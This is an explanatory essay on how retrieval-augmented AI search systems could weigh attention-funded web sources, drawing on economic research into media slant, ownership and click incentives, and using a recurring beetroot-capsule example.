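# How search-using AI models should weigh sources that profit from attention

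## Why does it matter to a search-using model how a source earns its living?

A search-using model is a language model that answers questions by looking up pages on the open web and writing from what it finds. ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot all do this. They use a general technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents when someone asks a question and passes both to the model. Engineers adopted RAG because a language model's built-in knowledge stops at the date of its training text, and because models sometimes write fluent but false statements when they have no document to work from.

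With retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an answer is about as good as the web pages it is built from, and the people who publish those pages need to make a living. Some sell subscriptions or vitamins, and some want a political party to win. Many sell their visitors' attention, and what attracts visitors is not always true. Human readers have some practice in allowing for this, since they can see the shop button and the sensational headline. A model receives mostly text, and whether it makes a similar allowance depends on choices its builders made at several stages between the question and the answer.

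### One claim, four pages

Suppose a man on blood pressure medication asks a search-using model whether beetroot capsules work as well as his tablets. Four web pages contain the claim that they do.

A news agency, which sells its reports to newspapers and broadcasters, reported that, according to researchers, a daily beetroot capsule lowered blood pressure as much as a standard tablet over eight weeks in a trial with forty volunteers. It also quoted an outside cardiologist who wanted to see a larger trial. An advertising-funded tabloid rewrote the report under the headline "Beetroot pill as good as blood pressure tablets" and left out the cardiologist. The host of a video channel, who lives on a share of the platform's advertising income, read the tabloid's story aloud and added that doctors would prefer viewers not to know. A company that sells beetroot capsules wrote about the trial on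 its blog, with a link to the researchers' paper and a button for ordering three months' supply.

So four pages agree, but all of them are based on the same forty volunteers. If the claim is false and the man believes it, he may stop taking a drug he needs.

### From question to citation

Each of those pages can gain or lose weight at several stages as a model produces an answer. In its textbook treatment of RAG, *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) lists seven stages, from indexing to attribution. Commercial products differ in the details and keep many of them private, but the stages are an adequate guide.

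Before anyone asks a question, indexing software converts web pages into clean text, cuts the text into chunks and stores each chunk in searchable form. A page missing from the index has no weight. The conversion also determines which facts about a page survive. Van Duijn and colleagues advise keeping headings, timestamps and authorship alongside the text, but they don't list who pays the publisher. They suggest chunks of 300 to 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so in a long blog post, the company's mention that it sells capsules can easily land in a different chunk from the sentence about the trial.

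Then the system has to turn the man's question into a search. Tannenbaum, who works for a company that measures how visible brands are in AI answers, points out in *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) that the system may not search for the man's own words. It may split one request into several queries, or skip the search and answer from what the model learned in training. The wording of a query affects which sources it finds. A search for "beetroot as good as blood pressure tablets" favours the tabloid, because its headline contains nearly the same words. In one common technique, the model first guesses an answer and the system then looks for text resembling the guess. If the guess is yes, pages in favour of the capsules presumably have an advantage.

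Ranking comes next. The search system scores chunks against the query and keeps the best. An older family of methods counts words. Its standard formula, BM25, gives a text points for each query word in it, more for rare words, with diminishing returns for repetition and a correction for length. A newer family uses a neural network to turn the query $q$ and the document $d$ into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two:

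$$\mathrm{sim}(q,d)=\frac{\vec{q}\cdot\vec{d}}{\|\vec{q}\|\,\|\vec{d}\|}$$

It equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge.

Reranking is a second pass, in which a slower and more accurate model reorders the candidates before the language model reads any of them. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest reranking about a hundred passages and sending on six to twelve. This step eliminates most of the remaining pages, so it is an obvious place to add a score for the source. Without one, the reranker, like the first pass, measures how well a passage fits the question.

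The system then packs the surviving passages, removing duplicates, trying to cover different aspects of the question, and preferring recent or specialised sources. The textbook calls the result "a curated, trustworthy information set", but those steps are not enough to make it trustworthy. A duplicate filter will catch a word-for-word copy of the agency's item but may well miss the tabloid's rewrite, and then one small trial looks like several findings.

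The model reads a handful of passages, each with a source name, a web address and a date, and writes its answer from them. At this stage, weighing the sources is a matter of judgement and phrasing. The model can report the cardiologist's doubt or omit it, and it can attribute the claim to a company that sells capsules or state it as fact. It can count four pages as four independent sources. It can also decline to answer because the evidence is too thin. It can use what it knows about the publishers to make these choices, provided that the agency's item is among the passages.

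The citations come last, as links that let a reader check the answer. They are an imperfect record of the earlier steps, because Tannenbaum notes that a page can influence an answer without being cited, and that a cited page may have contributed little. Anyone who studies AI search from outside therefore has to choose which pages to examine. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a test of the web pages behind AI answers, counts only the addresses in the final answer and leaves out pages the system visited but didn't cite.

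### What relevance leaves out

Most of this machinery measures relevance, which has a narrower meaning in search engineering than in ordinary speech. *Coverage, Not Averages* (2026), a paper on evaluating retrieval, counts a document as relevant if it contains information that would satisfy the need behind the query. Its instructions to assessors list confusing relevance with document quality as a common pitfall. That separation is sensible for someone building a search engine, because an excellent page can be about something other than the query.

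The trouble starts when nothing further along the line puts quality back in. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, write the standard RAG system as

$$\hat{y}=G(q,R(q,D))$$

where $D$ is the collection of documents, the retriever $R$ picks those most similar to the question $q$, and the language model $G$ produces the answer $\hat{y}$ from the question and the picked documents. The formula has no term for who published what. Their example is the question of what causes COVID-19. A page blaming 5G phone masts is squarely on topic, and a retriever that scores only similarity has no ground for placing it below a page that names the virus. A false page can even have an edge, because its writer is free to shape the text to the question while an honest writer has to stay with the facts.

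Web search engines use more than similarity to rank pages. They have long counted links from other sites as a kind of endorsement, and Google pays human raters to judge the quality of pages. A model that searches through such an engine benefits from some of that work, though it is hard to tell from outside how much of the benefit remains after the later stages. Links are also more direct evidence that other publishers are interested in a page than that the page is accurate.

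Jin and colleagues show what a fuller assessment would have to include. Relevance is one of their eight criteria. The others include factual accuracy, neutrality, the transparency of a site's ownership and funding, and how much advertisements get in the way of the text. The tabloid's beetroot story might score near the top on relevance but poorly on most of the other criteria.

### Who counts as an attention-funded source

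Engagement means measured audience attention. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) define it as any action a user takes on an item, including clicks, likes, comments and time spent reading or watching. They distinguish it from quality, which they treat as a score for the item that doesn't depend on who is looking at it. An attention-funded source is a publisher whose income or reach depends mainly on engagement.

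When a reader opens an online article, the page generally displays advertisements, and the publisher can charge more for them if it knows enough about the reader to target them. A reader who arrives from a social media feed may also later subscribe. Capozza, Haaland and colleagues (2026), in *News Consumption in the Digital Age*, stress that both kinds of income depend on someone opening a particular item. Printed newspapers sold stories as a bundle, so editors could not tell which story had sold a copy. Online, each story brings in its own income, which editors can track by the minute.

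Reach belongs in the definition because a publisher can depend on attention without living on advertising. In 2020, American newspapers earned more from readers than from advertisers for the first time in data going back to 1956, mainly because their advertising income had collapsed. Capozza and colleagues think the problem is not fading, since even a newspaper that lives on subscriptions finds new subscribers through platforms that rank stories by engagement. "Mainly" therefore covers a range with no sharp cutoff. Tabloids and video channels clearly fit the definition. News agencies mostly fall outside it because their customers pay for a service, although many of those customers chase clicks themselves.

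Unlike other interested parties, an attention-funded publisher needs people to open the page but has no direct need for them to believe it. The advertisement beside the beetroot story earns the publisher the same amount whether the man believes the story and throws his tablets away or laughs at it. A partisan outlet wants its readers to take one side. A state propagandist serves a government, which may fund the operation at a loss for years. A marketer, such as the company with the capsules, wants a sale. An honest but careless writer gains nothing from a mistake and would correct it if somebody pointed it out.

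First Draft's *One year on, we’re still not recognizing the complexity of information disorder* summarises a study for the Council of Europe in which Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan sort the motives of people who create misleading content into financial, political, social and psychological ones. They object to lumping those who want profit together with those who want power. The distinction matters in practice because a publisher who wants clicks will drop a subject when it stops attracting them, while a propagandist will continue.

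The groups still have much in common. They can all mislead without saying anything false, because choosing which true facts to print and how to word them is often enough. This is usually called slant. They all print true things too, when the truth suits their interests or they have no reason to depart from it. And a model that sees only a 400-token chunk of plain text sometimes cannot tell which group wrote it.

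One page can also belong to several groups at once. The best-known case is Veles, a town in what is now North Macedonia, where in 2016 local people ran more than a hundred websites with often false stories in favour of Donald Trump. University of Haifa's *The Recipe for Fake News* (2020) describes the sites as purely attention-funded. The operators began by attacking both American candidates, but attacks on Trump drew few likes and shares, so they switched to the stories that made more money. An average page earned about $1,200, in a country with an average monthly salary of around $400. OCCRP's *The Secret Players Behind Macedonia's Fake News Sites* (2018) gives a more complicated account, tracing the first of the town's American politics sites to a lawyer who called himself a right-leaning libertarian and worked with openly partisan American writers. He too had tried liberal material and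 found that conservative material earned more. His site was also careless, and at least once ran an article from The Onion, a satirical paper, as real news.

The business has since spread and moved to video. *Paid actors, AI writing* (Tani, 2026) describes "ghost creators" who reach millions of viewers with nearly identical, sensationalised attacks on Democrats, and *Hate for profit* (ISD, 2026) describes a network in Sri Lanka that makes money from anti-migrant messages aimed at Britain. A model that sorted these sources by content would class them as partisan, even though they make their money the way the tabloid does.

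### Record, motive and claim

The word "credible" means different things when applied to a newspaper, a witness and a rumour. *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023) separates the credibility of the source from that of the medium and the message. *Social web and Wikipedia* (2025) further divides source credibility into expertise and trustworthiness, but trustworthiness itself mixes telling the truth with meaning well. For weighing web pages, it is more useful to separate the source's record, its motive, and the likelihood of the particular claim.

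A source's record is how well its earlier reports held up when someone checked them. Together with competence in the subject, the record is the basis for judging source reliability, or how far one can trust a source in general. People often use reputation as a substitute for the record, but Hwang and colleagues caution that the two can differ and that obscure sources have no reputation to go by. A good record also doesn't guarantee that the next report is true. *RAVE* (2025), a system for detecting checkable claims, gives every web domain a reliability score between 0.4 and 1.0. According to the paper, the score estimates the source's general reliability and doesn't establish whether any single claim is true.

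Motive is what the source stands to gain if people open, share, believe or act on the report. It varies with the subject. The capsule company has a strong interest in beetroot and none in a rail strike, whereas the tabloid has some interest in any story that could attract readers. An outsider usually has to infer motive. When the social media platform X began to display where accounts are based, some popular accounts of apparent Trump supporters appeared to be run from abroad. Axios' *X's new location feature exposes political accounts based outside the U.S* (2025) offers two possible explanations, a foreign influence campaign or the payments X makes to accounts with large audiences, and the posts would look the same under either.

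The third item is how likely the claim itself is to be true, whoever makes it. The technical name is information credibility. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume considered all three items in his essay on miracles, which LOUIS Pressbooks reprints. Among the grounds for doubting witnesses, he lists doubtful character and, separately, that "they have an interest in what they affirm". He then argues that the stranger the reported fact is, the less any testimony can support it. He quotes a Roman proverb about a story too unlikely to believe even from Cato, a statesman famous for his honesty.

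Intelligence services make the same separation in the Admiralty Code, which grades the source with a letter and the report with a number. Bayesian reasoning starts with how probable the claim was before anyone reported it. The source's record and motive then affect the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false.

The three differ in the case of the beetroot capsules. The agency has the best record, but the claim it passed on is still surprising and based on a trial of forty people. The tabloid and the video host would have run the story on a slow day whether or not it was likely to hold up. The company has the strongest motive of the four to claim that capsules work, but its blog is the only page that links to the researchers' paper. A cardiologist who follows the link can judge the trial directly, with little need to rely on the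 company's word.

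## What makes a news outlet slant its reports?

In late 2003, three news outlets described a battle that American troops had fought in Samarra, Iraq. Fox News opened by reporting that the troops had killed at least 54 Iraqis while fending off ambushes. The New York Times wrote of "as many as 54" dead insurgents and added that Iraqis disputed the number. Al Jazeera attributed the 54 to the American military, said that commanders had no proof, and reported that the only bodies at the city's hospital were those of civilians. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) uses these openings to illustrate slant. All three could be accurate, yet they leave very different impressions of the battle.

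Economists divide the causes of slant into supply and demand. Supply-side bias comes from the people who make the news or have power over them, such as owners, reporters and governments, while demand-side bias comes from outlets giving their audience what it wants to read. The distinction helps in guessing which way an outlet leans, because supply-side bias follows an owner's interests and demand-side bias follows the readers' beliefs. Competition also affects the two differently.

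### Owners, reporters and governments

An owner who cares about politics may give up some profit to influence opinion. *Media Bias in the Marketplace* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone, 2014), a review of the theory, explains that this influence is limited because people stop reading an outlet that is too slanted to be useful, so the owner can no longer persuade them. Competition reduces slant further if readers want accurate news, because either of two slanted outlets can take the whole audience by being slightly less slanted than the other. In the simplest version of the theory, both keep reducing their slant until none remains, even if their owners support the same party.

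Reporters can slant the news at outlets whose owners care only about money. The economist David Baron suggested that some journalists accept lower pay in return for freedom to push their own views. An owner who allows this loses some readers but saves on wages.

Governments can try to pay news outlets to suppress a story. *Competition and Truth in the Market for News* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2008) gives a simplified version of a model by Timothy Besley and Andrea Prat. Suppose $N$ outlets all have the same damaging story, and an outlet that printed it alone would earn $R$. Each outlet must be paid at least $R$ to stay quiet, so silencing them all costs the government at least $N \times R$. If the story is worth $1 million and the government values silence at $5 million, it can silence five outlets but not six. The Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, were similarly hard to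 suppress. When a court stopped the New York Times from publishing them, the Washington Post took over.

So competition is usually a good remedy for supply-side bias. It works by making outlets give readers what they want, so it helps less if readers want slant.

### Readers who like to be agreed with

*The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) assumes that people enjoy news that confirms what they already believe. It illustrates slant with two newspapers that report a rise in unemployment from 6.1 to 6.3 percent without printing anything false. One runs the headline "Recession Fears Grow", gives the new level without the old one, and quotes a gloomy economist. The other runs "Turnaround in Sight", mentions an increase of just 0.2 percent without the level, and quotes a cheerful strategist.

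In their model, a newspaper learns some data $d$ and publishes $n = d + s$, where $s$ is the slant. A reader who believes $b$ gets the following satisfaction from the paper:

$$U=\bar{u}-\chi s^2-\phi(n-b)^2-P$$

Here $\bar{u}$ is the basic value of having news and $P$ is the price. The number $\chi$ measures how much the reader dislikes slant, and $\phi$ measures how much they dislike being contradicted.

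Take a single newspaper whose readers all share the belief $b$. It can charge the most if it publishes

$$n=\frac{\phi}{\chi+\phi}\,b+\frac{\chi}{\chi+\phi}\,d$$

The newspaper prints a weighted average of what its readers believe and what the data show. If readers don't mind being contradicted, $\phi$ is zero and the newspaper prints the data.

If a second newspaper enters the market, both papers publish the same slanted news as before, and competition only drives the price down to zero. Mullainathan and Shleifer expect this on subjects where most of a country's readers agree, such as a distrusted foreign power or the prosecution of an unpopular group.

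If readers disagree, a single paper that wants to sell to all of them aims for the middle. Two competing papers move further apart than their readers would like. With beliefs spread evenly from −1 to 1, and $\chi$ and $\phi$ both equal to 1, the papers slant towards −1.5 and 1.5, beyond the most extreme readers. They move apart because similar papers have to undercut each other's prices, whereas readers of very different papers won't switch to save a little money, so both papers can charge more. An outlet's slant is therefore a poor guide to how extreme its readers are.

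That last result needs some care when applied to attention-funded sources, since many of them charge readers nothing. In older theories without prices, two outlets both take positions near the middle. Gentzkow and colleagues show that free outlets funded by advertising can still take different positions, because each gains readers who wouldn't read an outlet in the middle. In their model, each outlet slants its reports exactly as far as its own readers want. Shleifer (2015), in *Matthew Gentzkow, Winner of the 2014 Clark Medal*, describes historical evidence of this separation from a study of American newspapers in the period when many cities had several. Competition was a key reason for their political variety, and papers took different sides partly to avoid sharing the same readers and advertisers.

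### What a reader of both papers can recover

Mullainathan and Shleifer also consider a "conscientious reader", who reads everything. They assume that all newspapers start with the same facts and slant their reports by leaving some out, never by inventing any. Suppose there are ten facts about the economy, six encouraging and four worrying. An optimistic newspaper prints the six encouraging facts and one worrying one, while a pessimistic newspaper prints the four worrying facts and two encouraging ones. Someone who reads both learns all ten facts, but someone who reads two optimistic newspapers learns only what the less slanted one prints.

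The result in the original paper depends on this reader pooling facts rather than averaging impressions, although Shleifer describes the reader as averaging out the slants. In the numerical example above, if the data come out at 0.4, the papers publish 0.95 and −0.55, which average 0.2, half the true figure. Averaging doesn't recover the data because each report partly reflects the paper's readers.

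Gentzkow and Shapiro describe how newspapers covered the Crédit Mobilier affair, a nineteenth-century bribery scandal involving mainly Republican congressmen. Democratic and independent papers gave the scandal more space and reported more of the key facts than Republican papers did, and one Republican paper called the accusation a lie. Many people in large cities read more than one paper and could piece the story together. The Republican papers eventually reported the key facts too, presumably because their readers were going to hear them anyway.

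A search-using model can easily read a dozen outlets, which seems to make it an ideal conscientious reader, but the result holds only under three conditions. First, the passages that reach the model have to come from opposed outlets, and a question worded the way one side would word it may retrieve mostly that side. Second, the outlets need separate access to the facts. Gentzkow and Shapiro point out that extra outlets add little if they reprint the same wire story, and the four beetroot pages have the same problem. Third, the answer has to combine facts from the different outlets, because a summary such as "Some outlets are optimistic and others are worried" leaves most of those facts out.

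When a whole national audience agrees on a subject, more reports from that country's press will mostly repeat the same slant. A model has an advantage over a newspaper reader because it can search for outlets whose audiences believe something else. On Samarra, a model that has read Fox News would learn more from Al Jazeera than from a second American channel with similar viewers.

Mullainathan and Shleifer also assume that the conscientious reader is too small a part of the audience to affect what newspapers print. That may not be true of a search-using model that answers questions for millions of people.

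### Readers who want the truth

Demand-side bias can arise even when readers don't prefer news that agrees with them. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's reputation model, readers want only the truth and outlets want only to be thought accurate, but outlets still slant their reports towards what readers believe.

A surprising report is often a mistake. If a newspaper announces that scientists have achieved cold fusion, a sensible reader will suspect that the newspaper is wrong before changing their views on physics.

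Suppose readers are 80 percent sure that a government policy worked. An excellent outlet always finds out the truth, so readers expect it to report failure 20 percent of the time. An ordinary outlet finds out the truth 85 percent of the time. If it is honest, it will report failure 29 percent of the time, because some of its errors fall on policies that worked. A report of failure is therefore a sign that the outlet is ordinary. An ordinary outlet that wants to look excellent has to suppress some of these reports, and if readers never learn the truth, the share it suppresses is

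$$\sigma=\frac{(2\theta-1)(1-\pi)}{\theta(1-\pi)+(1-\theta)\pi}$$

where $\theta$ is the readers' confidence and $\pi$ is the outlet's accuracy. With these numbers, it is about 31 percent. The share grows as readers become more confident and shrinks as the outlet becomes more accurate. Everyone can end up worse off than if the outlet had been honest, including the outlet.

Outlets are less tempted to slant their reports when readers are likely to learn the truth soon, since an outlet caught in an error looks worse than one with a surprising report. If the chance of being found out is high enough, the ordinary outlet reports honestly. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore expect little slant in weather forecasts and sports predictions, and more in coverage of foreign wars, tax policy or the science of global warming.

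The evidence they collect is mixed but agrees with this. When American forecasters give a 20 percent chance of rain, it rains about 20 percent of the time. New York Times sports editors who picked winners from 1994 to 2000 showed no overall favouritism towards the two New York football teams, picking the Giants more often than average and the Jets less often. Weather and sport differ from politics in many ways besides how soon the outcome is known, so these cases are suggestive at best. The beetroot claim is slow to check, since a man who swaps his tablets for capsules may not notice for years that it was a mistake.

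A competing outlet can also expose an error, so competition reduces slant in this model. An independent competitor gains by reporting the truth, but an outlet with the same owner does best by repeating the first report, however many outlets that owner has. This gives a search-using AI model a reason to count owners as well as websites.

The two demand-side theories differ on the effects of competition because they differ on why people choose agreeable news. Gentzkow and Shapiro think both motives exist. Someone who listens to a partisan talk show for fun won't mind when another outlet points out what the host omitted, but someone who thought the host was accurate might. In one survey, nearly 30 percent of conservatives said they could believe all or most of what Fox News reported, compared with less than 15 percent of liberals. These answers are consistent with either theory.

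### Counting phrases in newspapers

To find out whether readers or owners influence slant more in practice, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, measured it in 433 American daily newspapers with about three quarters of the country's daily circulation.

They began with speeches in Congress in 2005. Republicans used the phrase "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, for the same tax. Democrats used them 35 and 195 times. The researchers dropped phrases that were too rare or too common in newspapers and kept the 1,000 that best separated the parties. For each phrase $p$, they then estimated how its share $f_p$ of a politician's phrases changed with $y$, the share of the vote that George W. Bush had won in that politician's district or state. This gave a starting level $a_p$ and a slope $b_p$ for every phrase. Finally they counted the phrases in each newspaper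 $n$, leaving out opinion pieces and Associated Press stories where they could, and calculated

$$\hat{y}_n=\frac{\sum_p b_p\,(f_{pn}-a_p)}{\sum_p b_p^2}$$

The result is an estimate of how Republican a newspaper's district would be if the newspaper were a member of Congress. The Washington Post used "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax", while the more conservative Washington Times used "estate tax" only 1.3 times as often as "death tax".

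Gentzkow and Shapiro then studied demand, using sales by postal area for 290 of the newspapers. They judged each area's politics from its residents' donations to the parties. Within the same city, right-leaning papers sold relatively better in Republican areas and left-leaning papers in Democratic ones. From this they estimated the slant that would earn each paper the most money. It averaged 0.460 on their scale, and the papers' actual slant averaged 0.473, so the typical paper was very close to its most profitable position. A paper that moved one standard deviation away from that position would lose about 18 percent of its variable profit, though that estimate is imprecise.

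The politics of a newspaper's market explained roughly 20 percent of the differences in slant. Among papers in the same state, readers accounted for 22 percent of the differences and owners for 4 percent, a share statistically indistinguishable from zero. Papers with the same owner had similar slants mainly because companies tend to buy papers in similar places. Owners' political donations didn't predict slant either.

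Gentzkow and Shapiro checked whether newspapers shape their readers' politics rather than the other way round. They repeated their analysis using only the part of local politics that church attendance predicts, since a newspaper is unlikely to affect how many people go to church, and got a similar result. They also looked for the influence of reporters, but stories from papers' Washington bureaus, whose staff mostly live in Washington, still followed the politics of readers back home. They detected no effect on slant from having a Republican governor.

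The 20 percent figure probably understates the influence of readers, because the phrase index is a noisy measure. When the researchers applied it to politicians, whose districts' votes they knew, about 63 percent of the variation was noise. If the index is similarly noisy for newspapers, then by a rough calculation readers explain perhaps 60 percent of the real differences in slant and owners about 10 percent. Correcting for noise doesn't change the ratio between them.

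The index compares newspapers with each other, not with the truth, so a paper in the middle of the scale could still be inaccurate.

### When owners do matter

Later studies, mostly of television, found larger effects of ownership. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) estimated which slant would attract the most viewers to each American cable news channel. For Fox News, that slant was much more centrist than its actual slant. They also found that the channels' slants moved further apart between 2000 and 2012.

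This is weaker evidence about owners than it first appears, because the slant that attracts the most viewers may not earn the most money. Cable channels also collect fees from cable companies. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, newspapers give up readers in the middle to charge higher prices, even though their owners have no political preferences.

A change of owner is a better test. Martin and McCrain (2019) analysed more than 7 million news segments from over 700 local television stations, some of which the Sinclair Broadcast Group bought. At those stations, national coverage rose by 25 percent and the coverage moved to the right. In the Niskanen Center's *Can TV News Keep Politics Local*, McCrain explains that he and Martin compared each station with others in the same local market, so a change in local opinion would have affected both. The stations weren't following their viewers either,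 since they lost viewers as they moved right, according to Andrews (2019) in *Media Consolidation Means Less Local News, More Right Wing Slant*.

These findings can be reconciled with the newspaper study, which estimated how much of the variation in slant across hundreds of papers was due to owners. If most owners follow their readers and one imposes its own slant, owners as a group will explain little of the variation, even though that one owner has a large effect. Gentzkow and Shapiro also examined three changes of newspaper ownership and found no clear movement towards the slant of the buyer's other papers, but three cases can't rule out that a company like Sinclair changes the outlets it buys.

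Slant can also save money. Good Authority, a political science site, points out that Sinclair sends the same national segments to all its stations, which costs less than local reporting, and that its ratings fell only slightly. So the company may have given up little or no profit.

Owners also have more freedom to slant coverage of subjects that matter a lot to them and little to their readers. Gentzkow and Shapiro make this point, citing a 1996 telecommunications law that received more favorable coverage from newspapers whose parent companies stood to gain. An index of 1,000 phrases across a year would barely reflect that difference. They also warn that their results may not hold in countries with more state ownership or less press freedom.

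The evidence suggests that the audience's beliefs are a good first guess at an ordinary outlet's slant. The guess needs correcting when the outlet belongs to a chain with a known slant, or when the story concerns the owner's business.

Slant can also spread between outlets with different owners. *Media Slant is Contagious* (2022) found that local newspapers' language became more Republican in counties with greater exposure to Fox News, and that the shift seemed to extend to local stories, which Fox doesn't cover. If Fox changed readers' opinions and the papers followed their readers, this is an indirect form of demand-side bias. Whatever the cause, when a cable channel and a local paper agree, a model can't assume that they reached the same view independently.

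### What to discount

Gentzkow and colleagues distinguish slanting a report through selection and summary from distorting the facts outright. They know of no systematic count of how common each is, but think selection and summary play a large role. Reports slanted by selection and summary usually still get events, dates and official figures right.

Shleifer illustrates slant with two headlines from 2004, when same-sex couples began to marry in Massachusetts. The Washington Post's headline mentioned decades of "Courting and Waiting", and the Washington Times put the word "marry" in quotation marks. A reader of either paper would have known what happened and where. Slant is more likely to mislead readers about forecasts. In November 2013, as the deadline for repairing a government health insurance website approached, the Washington Post's headline cited officials who said the site would meet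 the deadline, while the Wall Street Journal reported in its headline that the site would probably miss it.

A search-using model can therefore keep most of the specific, checkable facts in a slanted report from an established outlet, but should give much less weight to its headline, adjectives, predictions and choice of expert. It should infer little from what the report leaves out. In the first weeks of the Crédit Mobilier affair, a Republican paper's omission of a fact was better evidence of the paper's slant than of what the congressmen had done.

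Details that slanted reports agree on can still be wrong. All three reports from Samarra include the figure of 54 dead, but it came from the American military. The agreement of three very different outlets is good evidence that the military gave that number, and much weaker evidence that 54 people died. None of this applies to publishers who make things up, as some of the Veles websites did. With those, the model has to check the facts as well.

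## Does competing for attention make reporting less accurate?

A reader can judge a news story only after opening it, and by then an attention-funded publisher has already earned its money. That gives the publisher a reason to focus on whatever makes people click. But readers who feel cheated may not come back, so in theory the effect on accuracy could be large or negligible.

According to Capozza and colleagues, the New York Times gets about 69 percent of its revenue from subscriptions and 20 percent from advertising, whereas many digital outlets depend mainly on advertising. A printed newspaper could pay for a long investigation with money from its sports pages, but when a publisher earns money story by story online, an investigation that attracts few clicks looks like a loss. As with slant, competition for readers improves accuracy only if readers care about accuracy and can check it.

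Most of the research measures tone, topic or reach. Software can count words and clicks in millions of articles, but judging their accuracy requires a reliable account of the facts.

### What gets a headline clicked

The website Upworthy, a pioneer of clickbait, used to test several headlines for the same story on randomly chosen visitors. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) examined 22,743 of these experiments, 12,448 of which met the criteria for its main analysis. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each extra negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3 percent, and each extra positive word lowered it by 1 percent.

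That effect is small. About 1.4 percent of the people who saw a headline clicked on it, so one more negative word brought roughly three extra clicks per 10,000 views. The choice of headline as a whole could matter far more. In one test, a headline that asked readers to imagine being raped at work had a click-through rate of 0.92 percent. Another headline for the same story, which asked for twelve minutes of their time in support of "our troops", had a rate of 0.21 percent.

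The study measured clicks and tone, but nobody checked whether the negative headlines were less accurate. The data are also old. Digital Content Next's *Do negative headlines drive news traffic* (2023) points out that they date from 2013 to 2015 and asks whether readers would still behave the same way.

Publishers seem to have moved in this direction. Nickl, Moussaïd and Lorenz-Spreen (2025), in *The evolution of online news headlines*, tracked about 40 million headlines from English-language outlets over two decades. Headlines became more negative in both the quality press and the tabloids, according to *Online headlines shift from concise to click-worthy*, a Max Planck Society press release about the study. But a twenty-year trend could have many causes, including an increase in bad news.

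Experiments on writers give better evidence about the cause. *How digital media markets amplify news sentiment* (Berger, 2024) describes a plan to pay some journalists a flat fee and others by the click, then show their work to readers. Capozza and colleagues report that the financial incentive led to more negative and more emotional headlines. Those headlines attracted more attention, but readers learned less from them.

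Nickl, Hills and Lorenz-Spreen (2026), in *How an Attention Economy Affects News Headlines*, ran a similar experiment and were surprised to find that competing for clicks didn't affect how negative headlines were. It did affect how well they informed people. *The effects of an experimental attention economy on the production and consumption*, a fuller account of the same experiment, describes how 599 participants wrote headlines for 896 others to read. Writers who were paid per click in a competitive setting wrote more incomplete or incongruent headlines. Those headlines got no more clicks than the rest, and readers were more likely to click on headlines they rated as informative.

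The evidence on negativity is mixed, but both experiments suggest that click incentives make headlines less informative. Readers also may not want the negativity they click on. Capozza and colleagues describe a news app that let people choose how it presented each story. By far the most popular setting removed the opinions and kept the facts, and almost nobody asked for a more negative version.

### What a summary leaves out

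*The Attention-Information Trade-Off* (Serra-Garcia, 2026) measured accuracy directly. Serra-Garcia hired 149 freelance writers, who produced 595 short summaries of eight research articles on cancer, sleep, vaccines and climate. All the writers got the same kind of source material, but their instructions and the conditions for a $5 bonus differed. One group could earn the bonus if a reader then answered questions about the research correctly, a second if a reader clicked for more information, and a third if a reader picked the summary as one that people would share most.

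Coders who didn't know which bonus a writer had been working for divided each summary into pieces of information and compared them with the source material. Summaries written to inform had about 5.5 pieces on average, of which 4.3 were accurate, 0.35 were wrong or seriously incomplete, and 0.84 were the writer's own additions. Writers who wanted clicks included about 0.6 fewer accurate pieces, and those who wanted shares about 0.8 fewer. They added more of their own material instead, often to make the research feel relevant to the reader. The number of inaccurate pieces stayed between 0.35 and 0.39.

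Summaries written for clicks or shares more often left out details a careful reader needs. Among summaries written to inform, 48 percent mentioned who or what the researchers had studied, compared with 39 percent of those written for clicks and 34 percent of those written for shares. The tabloid's beetroot story similarly kept the exciting result but left out the cardiologist who wanted a larger trial.

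The finding that errors didn't increase depends partly on what counts as an error. Serra-Garcia's coders counted unsupported additions separately from misreported facts. She also looked for summaries that drew conclusions the research didn't support, such as telling readers to change their diet because of a correlation. Readers who followed that advice would probably call it inaccurate. About 29 percent of the summaries written to inform drew unsupported conclusions, and writing for shares raised the figure by 12 percentage points, a difference on the edge of statistical significance.

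Serra-Garcia also tested readers' comprehension, and people who saw only a summary written for clicks or shares scored 6 to 7 percentage points lower. The share who correctly identified who had been studied fell from 51 to 38 percent, and those who got it wrong were more likely to believe that the sample represented the American population. Summaries written for clicks also made people more likely to think that doctors officially recommended what the research had only suggested.

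The attention-seeking summaries also led more people to read further (about 25 percent instead of 20), and those people learned more because they saw the full research materials. In this experiment, that gain made up for most of the loss. But a search-using model that receives a single chunk of a tabloid story is like the majority who didn't click through to the full materials.

Real publishers may behave worse than these freelancers, who knew they were taking part in research on public health. But the freelancers were not journalists and had no newspaper's reputation to protect, so real publishers may also behave better. Serra-Garcia found broadly similar but smaller effects when she told GPT-3.5, an early language model, to write for clicks or shares. It also left out accurate information, but added much less information of its own than the freelancers did.

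### Which stories get written

In *Incentivizing Engagement*, Balbuzanov, Gars and colleagues (2025) tested click incentives at a Kenyan news site funded by advertising. The site normally paid writers 100 shillings (about a dollar) per article. For five months from September 2017, 72 randomly chosen writers stayed on that contract while 74 others were paid by page views, with nothing for an article that got fewer than 400 views. The writers chose their own subjects and didn't know the new contract was part of an experiment.

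Pay per click raised daily page views by 107 percent, even though the writers published 74 percent fewer articles. The share of their articles about politics rose by 33 percentage points, from about 35 percent, and the share about national instead of local news rose by 19 points. Headlines used 17 percent fewer positive words and no more negative ones, but the text of the articles became more negative. A measure of hateful, abusive or profane language rose by 83 percent, though from a very low level.

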